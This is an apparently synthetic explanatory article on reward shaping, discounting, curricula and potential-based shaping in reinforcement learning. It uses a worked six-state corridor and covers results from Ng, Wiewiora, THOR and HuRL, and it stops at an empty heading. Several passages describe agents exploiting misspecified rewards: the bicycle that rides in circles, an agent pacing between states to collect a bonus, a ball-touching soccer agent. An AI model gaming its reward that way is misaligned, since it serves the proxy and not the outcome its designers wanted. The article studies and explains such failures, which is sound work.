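# Reward shaping, dense proxy rewards and curricula: how long tasks become short ones, and where the foresight resides

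## Distant goals, immediate rewards and four meanings of horizon

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from a numerical reward. Often the reward that matters comes only at the end of a long run of decisions, as in chess. Learning from such a reward is slow, so people who train these systems commonly add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping, or put easy versions of the task before hard ones, which is called a curriculum. With such help, a system that weighs only the next few steps can often learn a task much longer than that.

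### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) cover in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward (a single number) and moves to a new state. The state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future, so the agent can choose well from the present state alone. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In large systems the policy is usually a neural network, though in small examples it can be a table with one row per state.

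The agent's aim is a large total reward over the whole run, with a discount for delay. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and each step of waiting multiplies a reward by it once. If R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it and so on, the quantity to maximise is the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0, only R₁ counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". Myopia does no harm if each action affects only the next reward, but it does when taking the immediate reward cuts off access to better ones later. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, says that discounting by γ is like giving the interaction a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step, so an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T expects to last about T steps. If each step takes a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about 20 steps,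 or two seconds.

A value function V gives, for each state, the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect under a given policy. A state's value can be higher or lower than its immediate reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent moves at random, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. One square gives a reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because it sends the agent to a spot near the edge of the grid, where the agent loses a point each time it bumps into the wall. Another square gives a reward of 5 but has a value of 5.3, because the rewards expected after it are positive overall. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, counting all later rewards.

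Sutton and Barto point out that an agent that has V*, the value function of the best policy, needs to look only one step ahead. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to γ times the V* of the state the action leads to, and it takes the action with the largest sum. This greedy choice uses local information but is still the best in the long run because V*, they write, "already takes into account the reward consequences of all possible future behavior".

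Most of the computation goes into finding V*. Sutton and Barto liken solving for it exactly to an exhaustive search through all possible futures, and estimate that for backgammon, with about 10²⁰ states, this would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. In practice, learners approximate V* from experience. The one-step choice takes little computation only because someone or something has already done the long computation, or a good enough approximation of it, and stored the result.

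### A corridor with two exits

A small task can illustrate all this with numbers. Six states, numbered 0 to 5, are in a row. The agent starts in state 0 and can move left or right. Entering state 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. State 0 has a door on its left, and leaving through it gives a reward of 0.1 and also ends the episode. Every other move gives no reward, and γ is 0.9.

The prize is five moves from state 0. It arrives four steps later than the reward for the first move, so V*(0) = 0.9⁴ = 0.656. That is well above the 0.1 at the door, so the best policy walks right. The other values follow the same way. State 5 has value 0 because nothing comes after it.

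| State | V* | Next reward, left | Next reward, right | One step plus γV*, left | One step plus γV*, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

A learner with γ = 0 considers only the two "next reward" columns. In state 0 it takes the 0.1. In states 1, 2 and 3 it has no preference, and in state 4 it goes right. More practice would not change this, because the fault is in the objective. An agent that moves at random from state 0 reaches state 5 in one episode out of six, so it collects the big prize many times, but that experience does not change the next reward for either move from state 0.

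Weighting future rewards too heavily also has a drawback. Murphy works through a similar row of states with a prize at one end. At γ = 0, only the state next to the prize has a preferred direction. At γ = 1, every action in every state has the same value because the agent can always get to the prize eventually, so the values don't show which way to walk. At γ = 0.9, the shorter path is worth more. The discount makes V* rise steadily along the corridor, from 0.656 to 1.

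An agent without V* could also search by trying out sequences of moves in a simulation before it acts. From state 0, a search of up to four steps finds nothing better than the 0.1 at the door, so the agent must search five steps ahead to find the reward of 1. With V*, it needs to search only one step ahead.

### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning it comes only at rare events such as success. A dense reward comes at most time steps. For example, Sutton and Barto mention researchers who taught a robot to walk by rewarding it at every time step in proportion to its forward motion. The natural reward for a chess program is sparse, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything before the end. A dense reward is often a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome people want.

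A shaping reward is one that the designer adds to the task's own reward to guide learning. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a reward of 0.2 for each step to the right and a penalty of 0.2 for each step back to the left, while the reward for the door stays at 0.1. A learner with γ = 0 now prefers right in every state, and it reaches state 5 even though the prize affected only its last choice. The designer could choose these rewards and penalties only because the designer knew where the prize was.

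Sutton and Barto advise against this because they think the reward should express what the designer wants, not how to get it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them while losing the game. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The danger depends on the form of the bonus. Potential-based shaping, which adds γ times a score for the next state minus the score for the present one, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. In a footnote, Sutton and Barto say they would rather put a designer's prior knowledge in the agent's initial policy or value function. The same advice ("the prize is on the right") can therefore enter the system in several places, and the resulting behaviour may look the same.

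A curriculum orders training tasks or starting states from easy to hard without changing the reward. In the corridor, a designer might start the first episodes in state 4, where one move to the right gives a reward of 1, then later episodes in state 3, and so on back to state 0.

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), the psychologist B. F. Skinner compared the trainer to a sculptor working a lump of clay. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, identifies that article as the first to use the term in print. Skinner held that a reward must come almost at the same moment as the behaviour, since a delay of even one second destroys much of its effect. A trainer who wants a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose therefore cannot just wait for the touch, and first rewards any movement, then a turn towards the cupboard, then only steps that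 bring the dog nearer, then only movements of the nose towards the handle. Skinner called the general method successive approximation, and he thought that even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes to teach this trick. In present terms, the method both adds rewards along the way and keeps raising the standard, as a curriculum does.

The dog never has to think about the handle in advance, because the trainer does that. Skinner remarked that when people teach pigeons to play tunes on a toy piano, the experimenter's skill limits the result as much as the bird's. But he also described shaping that happens without a plan. A busy mother answers her child only when it raises its voice, gets used to the new level, and then answers only louder calls. She gradually trains the child to shout, though she doesn't want it to. A sequence of immediate rewards can evidently lead to a distant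 result that nobody had in mind.

### Four things called horizon

People who discuss long tasks talk about a system's "horizon", and they can mean any of four numbers.

The task length is the number of steps from the start of a task to its end. It depends on the task and, to some extent, on the policy, since a clumsy agent takes more steps. In the corridor, an agent that walks straight to the prize takes five steps.

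The discount horizon, the span over which rewards count in the training objective, is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten for γ = 0.9. It is a soft limit, so rewards beyond it can still affect the best policy. With γ = 0.6, the corridor's discount horizon would be 2.5 steps, but the prize five moves away would still be worth 0.6⁴ = 0.130 from state 0. That is slightly more than the 0.1 at the door, so the best policy would still be to walk right. Taking the reward at the door becomes better only when γ falls below about 0.56.

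Horizon can also mean the number of decisions before informative feedback, that is, before the rewards received so far are enough to tell a good action from a bad one. In the bare corridor this number is five. The designer's rewards of 0.2 per step reduce it to one without changing the corridor's length. Theorists have defined this idea precisely in more than one way, under the names "reward horizon" and "effective horizon".

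Finally, lookahead is computation about possible future states that the policy itself performs while acting. A chess program that works through possible replies before it moves does a lot of lookahead. A table that lists "right" for every state involves no lookahead, regardless of how its entries were produced.

When a table is trained with γ = 0.9 on the corridor with the extra rewards, the four horizons all differ: the task length is five steps, the discount horizon is ten steps, the wait for informative feedback is one decision and the lookahead is zero. Each can also change while the others stay the same. Setting γ to 0 cuts the discount horizon to one step, but the agent still completes the five-step task. Replacing the table with a program that simulates five moves before each choice raises the lookahead from zero to five, with no visible difference in behaviour. Inferring one horizon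 from another therefore needs care. The corridor shows that a system can handle a long task without planning ahead, even when its training objective covers only the next step.

### Where the foresight could be

A five-step task with a tempting door at the start seems to require foresight. From here on, foresight means that a present choice depends on information about its later consequences, wherever that information is stored. If we counted only what the agent works out on the spot, the table of "right, right, right" would involve no foresight, and there would be little left to investigate. Under the wider definition, the walk to the right does depend on information about the prize, and we can look for where that information is stored.

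When a myopic learner ends up solving such a task, does the foresight belong to the designer, to the reward or to the policy?

Suppose someone removes the prize from state 5, so that the 0.1 at the door is now the largest reward available. An agent that searches five moves ahead with an accurate model of the corridor takes the door at once. An agent whose table was trained on the task's own reward with γ = 0.9 keeps walking right until further training turns it round. An agent whose table was trained on the extra rewards with γ = 0 also keeps walking right, but further training does not help, because each step to the right still earns 0.2 and the door still earns 0.1. It will keep walking to the empty room until the designer revises the rewards.

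In that last case, it seems fair to say that the designer supplied the foresight through the reward and the policy stored only the conclusion. Large neural networks are harder to judge. A network trained to maximize only its next reward can still compute further ahead if doing so helps it earn that reward, and nobody can tell whether it does just by reading the network, as one can with a five-row table.

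## Proofs about which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

### The bicycle that went in circles

The best-known failure of reward shaping involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) gives the distance to the goal as 1,000 metres. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem that deals with such cases, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded this behaviour. The agent earned a reward on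 the side of each circle where it drove towards the goal and lost nothing on the other side.

The task can be learned without shaping. About twenty years later, Le, Chung and colleagues did so with newer algorithms, training a single agent to ride to the target without falling over, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model*.

The corridor of six states, again with γ at 0.9, is enough to reproduce the failure. Suppose the designer now adds 0.3 for every step to the right, on top of the prize of 1, and charges nothing for a step to the left. An agent in state 4 can finish and collect 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. Or it can step back to state 3 for nothing, return for 0.3, and go on like that:

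0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9³ × 0.3 + 0.9⁵ × 0.3 + … = 0.27 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.42

So the best policy under the new rewards is to walk to state 4, one step from the prize, and then alternate between states 4 and 3 forever.

A learner with γ = 0 still walks straight to the goal, as it did with the earlier bonus of 0.2. Pacing becomes the better choice only when γ exceeds about 0.89. The bonus therefore leads a learner that considers only its next reward to the goal, but gives a learner that is far-sighted enough a reason to pace instead.

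### Why potentials are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions can never do this. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, add the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this addition if and only if it is optimal without it. The potential can be any function of the state, even a badly inaccurate one.

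The proof is short. Let the agent start in s₀ and visit s₁, s₂ and so on, under any policy. Its return with shaping is

G′ = [R₁ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[R₂ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[R₃ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁). The second contains −Φ(s₁), which becomes −γΦ(s₁) after multiplication by γ, so the two cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and all the rest, and mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After n steps only the two ends remain:

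G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ)

The last term is zero if the episode ends in a state with potential zero. If the run goes on forever, the term still vanishes as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero. That leaves G′ = G − Φ(s₀), and the agent can't change Φ(s₀) because it is already in s₀.

Now write Q(s, a) for the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Every return from s falls by the same Φ(s), so the averages do too:

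Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, so the best action stays the best by the same margin, and the advantage Q − V does not change. Klassen notes that these identities hold for every policy, not just the best one, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. For example, a policy whose return is 0.05 below the best without shaping is still 0.05 below the best with it.

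In the corridor, a designer who knows only that the prize is on the right might set each state's potential to 0.3 times its number. The potential is zero at state 5 and on the far side of the door, because episodes end there. The table gives the resulting shaping rewards and the new Q-values of the best policy.

| State | Φ | Shaping reward, left | Shaping reward, right | Q′, left | Q′, right | Margin of right over left |
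|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.656 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.24 | 0.290 | 0.429 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.33 | 0.21 | 0.056 | 0.21 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.36 | 0.18 | −0.171 | 0 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.39 | −1.2 | −0.39 | −0.2 | 0.19 |

The margins in the last column are the same as in the corridor without shaping. Pacing no longer beats finishing either. A step back from state 4 gives −0.39 and the return gives 0.18, so pacing forever adds up to (−0.39 + 0.9 × 0.18) / (1 − 0.81) = −1.2. Finishing gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is better by exactly 1, the value of the prize from state 4 in the original task.

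*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the steps of a loop can earn shaping reward. Looping still gains the agent nothing over any other behaviour. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is −1 everywhere except at the end of the episode, where it is zero. Each step of a loop then earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1, so an agent that loops forever collects 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 in total. An agent that ends the episode at once also collects 1, in a single step.

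### Why other bonuses come without a guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Apart from the positive linear rescaling of rewards that utility theory already permits, any transformation that is not potential-based may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). Their proof shows how to construct, for an added reward that does not come from a potential, an environment in which that reward leads to a worse policy.

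That condition matters a good deal in practice, because a designer usually has one environment in mind and knows something about it. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a plain bonus for steps to the right leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the bonus is below about 0.27, the size at which pacing back and forth earns as much as finishing. But to calculate this limit, the designer must know the size of the prize and the moves available near it.

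Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general reason why adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the best policy unchanged. He rewrites the search for the best policy as a linear programme whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, apart from starts and discounting, and this constraint makes all the potentials cancel except those of the starting states. With any other form, including Φ(s′) − Φ(s) without the γ, the total added reward still depends on the unknowns, so the designer would have to fit the added reward to the particular transition probabilities.

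Leaving out the γ adds a small bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, which rewards the agent for being in promising states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises, for each individual task, the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies. That set can be larger than the potential-based family, but using it requires knowledge that the potential-based form does not.

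Rewards written by language models usually fall outside the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its own generated rewards do, since they omit the discount correction and can include penalties for stagnation. A bonus that the agent can collect only once, for reaching a milestone, cannot accumulate as the bicycle bonus did, but it can still change which of two routes is better. Bonuses at every step are riskier in tasks that end, because they can make a long episode worth more than a successful one.

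### A potential as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on a Q-learner as changing its initial Q-values. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values for every state and action. After each step, it moves one entry slightly towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest entry for the next state. The error is the difference between the target and the old entry.

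Wiewiora compared two such learners. The first starts with some table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The second receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q₀ + Φ, so its entries already include each state's potential. Suppose both have the same experiences. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's error. The second learner's error contains the same two terms because the discounted value of the next state includes γΦ(s′), and subtracting the old entry contributes −Φ(s). Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and by induction this continues for as long as the learners train.

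The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by the differences between a state's entries therefore behaves identically with either table. Such rules include the greedy rule and the most popular ways of adding random exploration.

For learners that store values in a table, putting a designer's knowledge into the initial value function, as Sutton and Barto preferred, is therefore equivalent to potential-based shaping. Wiewiora concluded that such learners should start with the potential in the table and skip the shaping rewards. He thought shaping might still offer some benefit in continuous state spaces.

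The equivalence helps to locate the foresight in the potential, which is the designer's forecast of how much each state will be worth. The potential gives the learner a first guess that experience can overwrite. Suppose again that someone removes the prize from state 5. After enough further training, a learner with γ = 0.9 and the potential in the table above will learn that walking right brings a total of 0 and the door brings 0.1, and will switch to the door, whereas a learner with the plain bonus of 0.3 will never switch.

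### Potentials for actions, and potentials that change

Designers often know which action is good but can't assign a number to a state. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues built on two extensions of the theorem to try to make shaping work with advice about actions.

In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum telescopes as before, but each Q-value now falls by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions. Suppose the designer of the corridor gives "right" in state 0 a potential of 1 and "left" a potential of 0. After training, Q′ is 0.656 − 1 = −0.344 for right and 0.1 for left. An agent that picks the action with the higher Q′ goes left, out by the door,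 even though the potential favours right and going right earns a higher return. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each Q′ before comparing actions.

The second extension, from Devlin and Kudenko (2012), lets the potential change during training. Their shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where each potential is evaluated when the agent arrives in that state. When the agent leaves a state, it gives back what it received on entering, so the potentials still cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result. Its potentials come from a vision-language model and estimate how close a state is to the goal. The method keeps improving them throughout training.

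Since those potentials depend only on the state, the final ranking of actions needs no correction. During learning, however, the estimates for two actions in the same state can be offset by different amounts. If an agent last tried "left" when the state's potential was low and "right" after it had risen, the offsets differ until the agent has tried both again.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

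Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to let a designer write down any reward at all, call it R†, and have the learner find a potential to match. Their method trains a second value function, Φ, alongside the main one, with −R† as its reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging the terms gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The shaping reward then equals the designer's advice on average, although it has the form of a difference between potentials. The authors also argued that the Q-values are off only by the initial potential Φ₀, so they would need no correction if Φ started at zero.

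They tested this on a small version of the bicycle problem, a grid of 20 by 20 squares with the goal in the opposite corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received the bonus directly got worse with practice because it learned to go round in a loop. The agent with the converted bonus learned considerably faster than one with no bonus. Each result was an average over 50 runs of 100 episodes.

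The two claims are hard to reconcile, though. If the shaping reward comes to equal the advice, the learner ends up training on the task's reward plus the advice, which is the same sum that made the other agent go in circles.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. At time t the Q-values are off by the current potential Φₜ(s, a), so Φ₀ is the right correction only for the very first state and action. Φ moves away from zero during learning, and the offset changes with it. The earlier experiments did not expose the error because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a two-by-two grid, where it rewarded the agent with 1 for each move away from the goal. The original method failed to converge to the best policy, even when they gave the agent more random exploration.

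Adding Φₜ(s, a) back at each choice restored the guarantee, but then good advice no longer helped. In the small grid, an agent with a good adviser learned more slowly than an agent with none. Steady praise from the adviser makes Φ more and more negative, so the correction added at each choice is more negative than the potentials used in the earlier rewards, which steers the agent away from what the adviser recommends.

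Their own solution does not change the reward. The agent learns the task's Q-values in the ordinary way and adds a bonus for the advised actions only when it chooses what to do. The weight on this bonus falls to zero over a set number of episodes. In their tests, the method recovered from bad advice and learned faster with good advice. The comparison somewhat favors the method because they chose the fading time to suit the advice. In the small grid, it was 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. Someone who does not know how good the advice is would have to guess the fading time.

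Researchers originally hoped to find a mechanical procedure that would make any advice harmless while keeping it useful. So far, either the advice has had to be expressed in terms of how good states are, or someone has had to decide when to stop using it.

### What happens where an episode stops

The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the proof disappears only under certain conditions, and training runs often violate them. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first brings 100 + 10γ and entering the second brings 1,000γ, so for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent chooses the state with no reward. The final state's potential is never subtracted because no further step follows.

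The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even when the trainer cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. The state where the episode stopped can keep its ordinary potential in other episodes. In the corridor table, this rule produces the −1.2 for the last step, which cancels the potential the agent built up on the way.

The same leftover potential can mislead several agents at once. In a two-step game described by Grześ, two players can end up with 10, 9 or −10. If the −10 outcome has a large enough potential, heading there becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone.

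The damage a leftover does depends on the discount γ and the length of the episode. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) considers a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps and a γ of 0.99. When an episode reaches that limit, the leftover is at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 4 per cent, of the largest potential. In a short episode, or with γ = 1, it can be as large as the potential.

Sometimes the violation helps. Suppose the trainer ends each episode in the corridor after four steps. No policy can now reach the prize, so the best one takes the 0.1 at the door. If the trainer forgets to set the potential to zero at the cut-off, the agent prefers to walk right to state 4, which earns it 0.9⁴ × 1.2 = 0.79. The potential substitutes for the prize the agent never reaches. The theorem no longer holds, and whether the behaviour improves depends on how accurate the potential is.

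### The same best policy, at a different speed

Invariance concerns the policy that is best once learning is complete. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which uses a language model to supply its potentials, notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. The paper does not test whether its own potentials help, because its pilot ran without shaping. It also adds a condition for actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy together with a value estimate and update that estimate partly from its own later predictions (bootstrapping). The invariance guarantee holds for them only if the value estimator uses the shaped reward consistently, both in training and in the targets.

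Wiewiora had already drawn a similar warning from his equivalence. In tasks where the agent must find a goal, Q-values that start too low can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The growth is only polynomial when the values start too high and the environment has no randomness, because untried actions keep their high values and the agent chooses them. A potential shifts those starting values, so it can shorten or lengthen the search.

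Even a constant added to the potential can matter. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* uses as its potential minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to lie between −1 and 0. Stepping into lava ends the episode, which resets the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, the best possible step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5. The discounted sum of shaping rewards over the whole episode is the same whichever step the learner takes, so a learner that counts all later rewards will eventually distinguish the two steps by the task's own reward. A learner with γ = 0 would step into the lava unless the task's own reward for doing so was lower by more than 0.38.

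By the paper's formula, adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode takes 0.01 from each ordinary step and 1 from the last one. The step forward then earns 0.11, and the step into the lava earns −0.5. The step into the goal also loses 1, which the task's reward has to offset. The shift leaves the best policy for the full task unchanged but changes which action has the largest next reward.

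Grześ points out that potential-based shaping, applied according to the rules, does not change the choices of the R-max algorithm, however informative the potential is. R-max builds a model of its environment and fully works out the best policy for that model, assuming that anything it has not tried often enough leads somewhere excellent. To give R-max useful hints, the designer has to put potentials on the states it does not yet know. Its plans end at those states, so the potentials affect its choices through the leftover term that the rules otherwise remove.

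For most learners, the best potential would be V*. Klassen explains that every state's value under the best policy would then be zero after shaping, which would make learning easy. Ng and colleagues therefore used rough estimates of V* as their potentials. In one experiment, the agent had to cross a grid with a penalty of 1 per move, and each move went in the intended direction with a probability of 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another, the agent had to visit four flags in order before the goal, and they scaled an estimate of the remaining steps by the share of subgoals still to come. To write either formula, someone must know where the goal is and roughly how long it takes to get there.

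A good potential therefore saves the learner work by supplying part of the answer in advance, but it does not shorten the problem the learner is formally solving. If γ stays at 0.9, the learner's objective covers the same stretch of future as before, and the advantages it has to estimate are unchanged. In state 0 of the corridor, for example, the value of going right exceeds that of the door by 0.556 under every potential, and that figure depends on a prize five moves away. Shortening the problem requires a further change, such as lowering the discount factor after adding the shaping rewards.

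## Proofs about when a shaped task can be solved by looking a few steps ahead

How far a designer can lower the discount factor depends on how good the potential is. If the potential is perfect, Φ equals V* in every state, and the shaped reward for an action is r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is that action's long-run value minus the best action's. The best action scores 0 on average and every worse action scores less, so a learner that maximises only its next reward follows the best policy.

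With γ at 0.9, every step to the right in the corridor then scores 0. The step from state 0 scores 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0, and the last step scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Leaving by the door scores 0.1 − 0.656 = −0.556, and a step back scores between −0.139 and −0.19, depending on the state. A learner with γ = 0 therefore walks the five steps to the prize.

### A crude potential

A designer rarely knows V*. Suppose the designer knows only that the prize is on the right and sets Φ(s) = 0.1s, with a potential of 0 at both exits. In state 0, a step to the right earns 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the door earns 0.10, so the myopic learner leaves by the door. Two steps to the right earn 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.162, so a learner that looks two steps ahead correctly goes right. A learner with γ = 0.9 chooses correctly in every state, as the invariance theorem guarantees.

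So the theorem protects the far-sighted learner and not the myopic one. For a learner that looks only a few steps ahead, a better potential buys a shorter search:

| Potential | Next reward in state 0, right | Next reward in state 0, door | Steps of search needed | Lowest discount factor that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | about 0.56 |
| 0.1s | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2 | about 0.11 |
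| V* | 0 | −0.556 | 1 | 0 |

The last column gives the discount factor that the learner applies to the shaped rewards, which the designer still calculates with γ = 0.9.

The crude potential slopes in the right direction but is much too low. It gives state 0 a value of 0 when the true value is 0.656, so leaving by the door seems to give up nothing. If the designer adds 0.6 to the potential of states 0 to 4, the potential is within 0.056 of the true value in every state. In state 0, a step to the right now earns 0.03 and the door earns −0.5, and the myopic learner chooses the right action in every state.

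### What an error in the potential costs

Ng proved a general result of this kind in his 2003 dissertation. According to *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018), he showed that a designer who shapes the reward with a potential close to V* can lower the discount factor without losing much.

Sun and colleagues limit the learner to looking k steps ahead instead of lowering the discount. They assume the learner has an estimate of V* with error ε, use it as the potential, and ask how much worse the learner's policy can be than the best policy. For a learner that looks one step ahead, they construct a task in which the loss is on the order of γε/(1 − γ).

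The task has two rows of states, and at every step the agent chooses which row to be on next. Each step on the lower row carries a penalty of 1, and steps on the upper row carry none. The true remaining penalty is therefore 0 from the upper row and 1 from the lower. Suppose the estimate is slightly more than 0.5 for the upper row and slightly less than 0.5 for the lower. Each estimate is off by only about 0.5, but the two are in the wrong order, so the one-step agent always picks the lower row. If it starts on the upper row with γ = 0.9, repeating this mistake at every step gives a total discounted penalty of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, when staying on the upper row would have given 0.

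Looking k steps ahead provably limits the loss to at most 2γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). At γ = 0.9, the limit is 18ε for one step, 8.5ε for two, 2.9ε for five and 1.1ε for ten. Looking further helps because the agent sees more of the real costs and because discounting shrinks the estimate's contribution.

The limit applies to an agent that plans k steps, carries out the whole plan and then plans again. With k = 2, such an agent in the two-row task keeps moving to the upper row and then the lower, and incurs a penalty of 4.26. If it replanned after every step, it would stay on the upper row and incur no penalty.

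This method depends on the leftover term γᵏΦ, which complicated the proof of invariance. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, note that the finite horizons people use to save computation bias potential-based shaping. Sun and colleagues introduce that bias on purpose, because the leftover potential stands in for the rewards after step k.

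The method, called THOR, was tested on simulated control tasks with 25 random seeds each. The expert for each task was a policy trained with a standard algorithm until it stopped improving. A value function was fitted to recordings of the expert's behaviour, and the learner received only this value function from the expert. In a version of Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum within 200 steps, looking 50 or 100 steps ahead clearly beat the standard algorithm. In four continuous control tasks of 1,000 steps, the learner had to look ahead about 20 to 30 per cent of the task length to do well, and it learned very little when it looked only one step ahead.

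Here an expert supplied the long-run information, which it had learned by training on the full task. The comparison does not count that earlier training, so it shows how much a second learner can save once the first has been trained. Even with this help, the learner looked 200 or 300 steps ahead, which is far from myopic. The recordings covered only a small part of the possible states, and the value function was a poor guide outside them.

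### Why a good potential does not make learning fast by itself

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that potential-based rewards need not speed up learning, even when the potential is V*, because they leave the discount factor unchanged. Someone also has to lower the discount factor to shorten the algorithm's planning horizon.

Lowering the discount factor in the objective is not always enough either. Many algorithms maximise the expected return from the starting states. With a discount factor of 0, that return depends only on the first action, so maximising it does not train the agent's later actions. But the agent needs to choose well in every state it will pass through. Q-learning can achieve this because it learns from each step separately.

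The method of Cheng and colleagues, called HuRL, changes the reward and the discount together. The designer supplies a heuristic h, a guess at V*, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The learner then trains on

reward: r + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)]  discount factor: λγ

E[h(s′)] is the expected guess for the next state. At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the learner uses only the next reward plus the discounted guess, so all its information about later steps comes from h. In between, the smaller discount gives later rewards less weight, and h stands in for the part that is lost. In the corridor with h(s) = 0.1s, a λ of 0.13 is enough to make the learner go right in state 0, with a discount horizon of little more than one step.

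The agent still plays through episodes of the original length, and only the training calculation uses the shorter horizon. λ rises towards 1 during training, so the learner gradually stops relying on the heuristic. Suppose someone removes the prize from state 5. A learner with γ = 0 that uses V* from the old corridor as its potential walks to state 4 and then paces between states 4 and 3 forever, because entering the empty room now scores −1 and stepping back scores only −0.19. A HuRL learner with the same outdated heuristic can find its way back to the door once λ is close enough to 1.

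### Bias, variance and guesses that err on the low side

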